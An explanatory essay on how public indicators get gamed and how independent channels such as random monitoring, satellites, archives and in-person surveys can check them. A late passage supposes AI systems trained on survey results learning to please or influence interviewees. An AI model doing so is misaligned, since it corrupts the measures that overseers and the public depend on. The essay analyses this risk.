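An indicator has to be public to create shared knowledge. A secret survey of hospital patients might alert the health minister, but nurses and voters would not learn from it what others know. But once an indicator is public, anyone who wants a better figure can see what to improve.

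Air monitoring in the United States shows how quickly this can become a problem. Many monitoring sites have measured particulates only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The air near these sites was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. In counties close to the legal limit, which had the most to lose from a bad reading, the gap was over 7%. Zou found no such gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired.

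Local governments may have helped make the air cleaner on days when the monitors were running. Cities were 10% more likely on those days to issue an air-quality warning, which asks people to drive and pollute less. The monitors accurately recorded air that was cleaner than usual, so no factory or official had to falsify anything.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a one-in-three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily sites were off. A published calendar cannot explain the 4% difference, but it could arise if local agencies switched monitors off on high-pollution days. The inspectors said the analysis did not show deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site. They advised the EPA to stop sharing the calendar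 widely and to screen sites regularly against other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

As this advice implies, an agency can publish its results and methods without announcing where and when it will measure. Choosing the days secretly and at random makes it much harder for a factory to benefit from timing its pollution. Under a published schedule of one day in six, a factory with ten very dirty days a year could put all ten on unmonitored days. If the agency instead gave every day a one-in-six chance of being monitored, the probability of catching at least one of the ten would be 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%, with the same number of measurements on average. The agency could publish the list of days afterwards so that outsiders could check whether the selection looked random. The random, unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat relied on the same principle.

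Somebody has to know which places were selected in order to send staff there. That person can leak the selection, and others can try to get hold of it, as Argentina's government did with the list of shops. For written records, the agency can avoid needing a secret. A hospital could submit all its discharge records before an official draws the ones to check in a public lottery. Nobody could tidy up only the chosen records, because they would not have been chosen yet. Air pollution has to be measured while it is present, so this method works for it only if the site collects samples every day and the lottery decides which ones a laboratory analyses.

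Random selection also costs money. Zou notes that the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative costs of a random one.

Keeping the selection secret doesn't fix a poor measure. It stops a factory from being clean only on test days, but it doesn't stop a school from drilling every pupil for a test that everyone knows leaves out writing. To discourage drilling, examiners can draw each year's tasks from a much larger pool, including some that have never appeared before. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare over time, so a reasonable compromise is to keep some tasks constant to show the trend and change the rest. If scores rose on the constant tasks and stayed flat on the new ones, drilling would be a likely explanation.

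### Night lights and automatic air monitors

Satellites can also check claims about economic growth. Towns usually become brighter at night as they grow richer, and a government can't make them brighter by inflating its growth figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth in gross domestic product with changes in night light. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

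Martinez first estimated how closely growth and light moved together in democracies, then found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. This suggests that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The excess was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, and many other differences between the countries did not explain it.

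He told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies' exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which no outsider can check. Autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, since their trading partners keep records of the same shipments. The existence of a second record may therefore be enough to deter exaggeration in part of an indicator.

Night light is a noisy measure. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* explains that even recalibrating the satellite's sensor adds noise. Martinez could find the pattern because he averaged over many countries and years, and his method gives much weaker evidence about one country in one year. The method also takes the democracies' figures as a baseline, although elected governments can falsify statistics too, as Argentina's did. If democracies also exaggerate, the 35% would measure only how much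 more autocracies exaggerate.

The relationship between night light and economic growth may not last either. A new data centre can add a lot to an economy but very little light, so real growth from AI could look like false reporting in satellite data. Night light has also been a good check largely because nobody was trying to increase it. If international lenders began to reward brighter cities, governments could install more lamps.

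Until about 2013, local environmental offices in China collected air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which had no way to validate them. Officials could leave out the worst hours or report lower numbers. The government then changed the channel itself, with a new system that sent readings from each station to the central government in real time.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found an immediate and lasting increase in reported particulates when stations switched over. The rise averaged 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. The instruments for this kind of particulate stayed the same, and satellite readings showed no jump on the day of the change, so only the reported pollution had changed.

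Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities separately and found clear signs of underreporting in 33. Underreporting tended to be greater in poorer cities and those with dirtier air, so the old figures were least reliable where people needed them most. Searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the change, though a concurrent publicity campaign about pollution may have caused some of the increase.

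A very small independent channel contributed to the reform. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings from its own monitor on Twitter, and US consulates in four other cities later did the same. Their readings were typically higher than the official ones and made people doubt the official figures. The Chinese government then tightened its air-quality standards in 2012 and built the automated network, at an expected cost of over 2 billion yuan. The few monitors outside the authorities' control helped make the problem public, though they could not have mapped pollution across China.

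Automation did not completely end the problem. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared local figures for 2015 to 2017 with data from the American monitors and found signs that some local governments were still misreporting, particularly on very polluted days. Press reports also describe officials spraying water in front of monitors, which changes the air that reaches the sensor but leaves the instrument and data link intact.

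Under the new system, hundreds of local offices no longer handle the readings, but every station now depends on the same central network. China's system guards against local tampering by raising an alert when neighbouring stations disagree. An error in the central software could affect all the stations equally without triggering an alert. The American monitors and the satellites remain useful because they could still reveal such an error.

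### Which channels are worth keeping

A society that expects AI to shape most of its indicators could pay to keep a few channels as free of AI as possible. The table compares five candidates.

| Channel | Cost | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person random samples | High, because interviewers must travel | People's opinions and living conditions | Few interviews, so rare problems are easy to miss |
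| Physical sensors | About $21,000 to $41,000 a year for one US air-monitoring site, in 1993 | One quantity in one place | Somebody can interfere with the surroundings or the data link |
| Satellites | High to launch, low for each further use | Large areas, including closed countries | Indirect and coarse readings |
| Archived raw data | Low | Anything that people or machines recorded | It preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones |
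| Proof that a respondent is human | Moderate | Online surveys | A real person can still submit an AI's answers |

**In-person samples** are the most versatile, since an interviewer can ask about almost anything and can see that a person is answering. A random sample of 1,000 gives a national percentage to within about three points, but it provides little information about any one town and is poor at finding rare harms. If an automated benefits system wrongly cut off one person in 1,000, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody in the sample was affected. Interviewers can partly make up for this by also asking open-ended questions about relatives and neighbours.

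**Physical sensors** are the best source for physical quantities such as dust, noise or the level of a river. Inspectors can test the whole channel at once by feeding a sensor a sample with a known value, such as air with a measured amount of dust, and checking whether the right number reaches the published record. By Zou's figures, monitoring a site every day cost about twice as much as monitoring it every sixth day, and the less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year across some 600 sites. That is a small saving for a national government, given that it left five of every six days predictably unmonitored.

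Satellites can check those sensors, but their coverage is limited. The one Zou used passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured the whole column of air above squares ten kilometres wide. It could miss smoke released at night, or a single dirty factory among many clean ones. Few organisations can launch a satellite, so researchers who appear to be checking one another may all be using the same images.

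**Archived raw data** lets later investigators repeat a calculation with better methods. METR could report three different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had kept the records of each run. An archive is trustworthy only if nobody can change it undetected. Agencies can deposit copies with several institutions that do not share staff or software, so that an altered copy no longer matches the others. Detailed records about people must also stay private, which limits who can hold them.

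Requiring survey panel members to prove they are human would keep out AI agents that open hundreds of accounts. It would not stop members from asking a chatbot what to write, which a third of participants on one panel said they had done. Strict identity checks might also drive away people without documents and make others less frank about their government. A pollster could interview a small group face to face and use the verified online group's answers only for questions on which the two groups agree.

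No candidate channel is adequate alone, and the strongest combinations use channels with different weaknesses. Sensors are precise but local, so satellites can add less precise coverage everywhere else. Surveys capture what people think, and archives let others check how the surveys reached their results.

Keeping these channels independent will probably be harder than setting them up. A finance ministry can call an expensive survey wasteful as long as it agrees with a cheap AI estimate, and anyone who prefers the estimate can blame the survey's small sample when the two disagree. Long-term funding that does not depend on each year's result would help, preferably from a body that gains nothing from good news. It would also help to have foreign or private bodies run some of the channels, as with the embassy's monitors.

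AI can also enter a channel that began without it, one convenient step at a time. An interviewer might visit people at home, then use one language model to transcribe their answers, a second to sort them and a third to write the summary. If the same models process the online surveys, the home visits no longer provide much of a check on those surveys. The agency could have people process a random tenth of the answers from start to finish and publish their results alongside the models' results.

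Finally, an independent channel can become a target because it works well. If developers train AI systems to score well on the in-person survey, the systems will gradually learn to do whatever pleases the people interviewed, and the survey will become another proxy. Developers could keep part of the results out of training and use it only to check for drift. This would protect the survey only partly, because officials who repeatedly chose the systems with the best survey results would still favour any that had learned to influence the answers.

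### What none of these channels measures

Sensors and satellites record physical conditions, but people have to decide whether those conditions are good. A satellite can show that a city is brighter, and an air monitor can show that its air is cleaner, but neither can show whether residents have more say over how they live. Christiano's distinction between wealth on paper and real control over resources is hard to measure this way, because there is no obvious instrument for control.

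Interviews come closest to being independent, since people can describe what has happened to them. But an interview records what a person thinks now, not what she would have thought without years of advice, news and conversation from AI systems. Suppose 80% of a city's residents tell an interviewer they are satisfied. That figure may accurately measure their answers, but it would be the same whether AI had improved their lives or lowered their expectations.

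An experiment could partly separate these explanations. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to do without AI-selected news and advice for a year, then compare their judgements of the same schools and hospitals with everyone else's. Those people would still talk to friends who used AI, and visit schools and hospitals that AI helped to run. The comparison would measure how AI affects one person's judgement, but it could not show how a society that had never used AI would judge.
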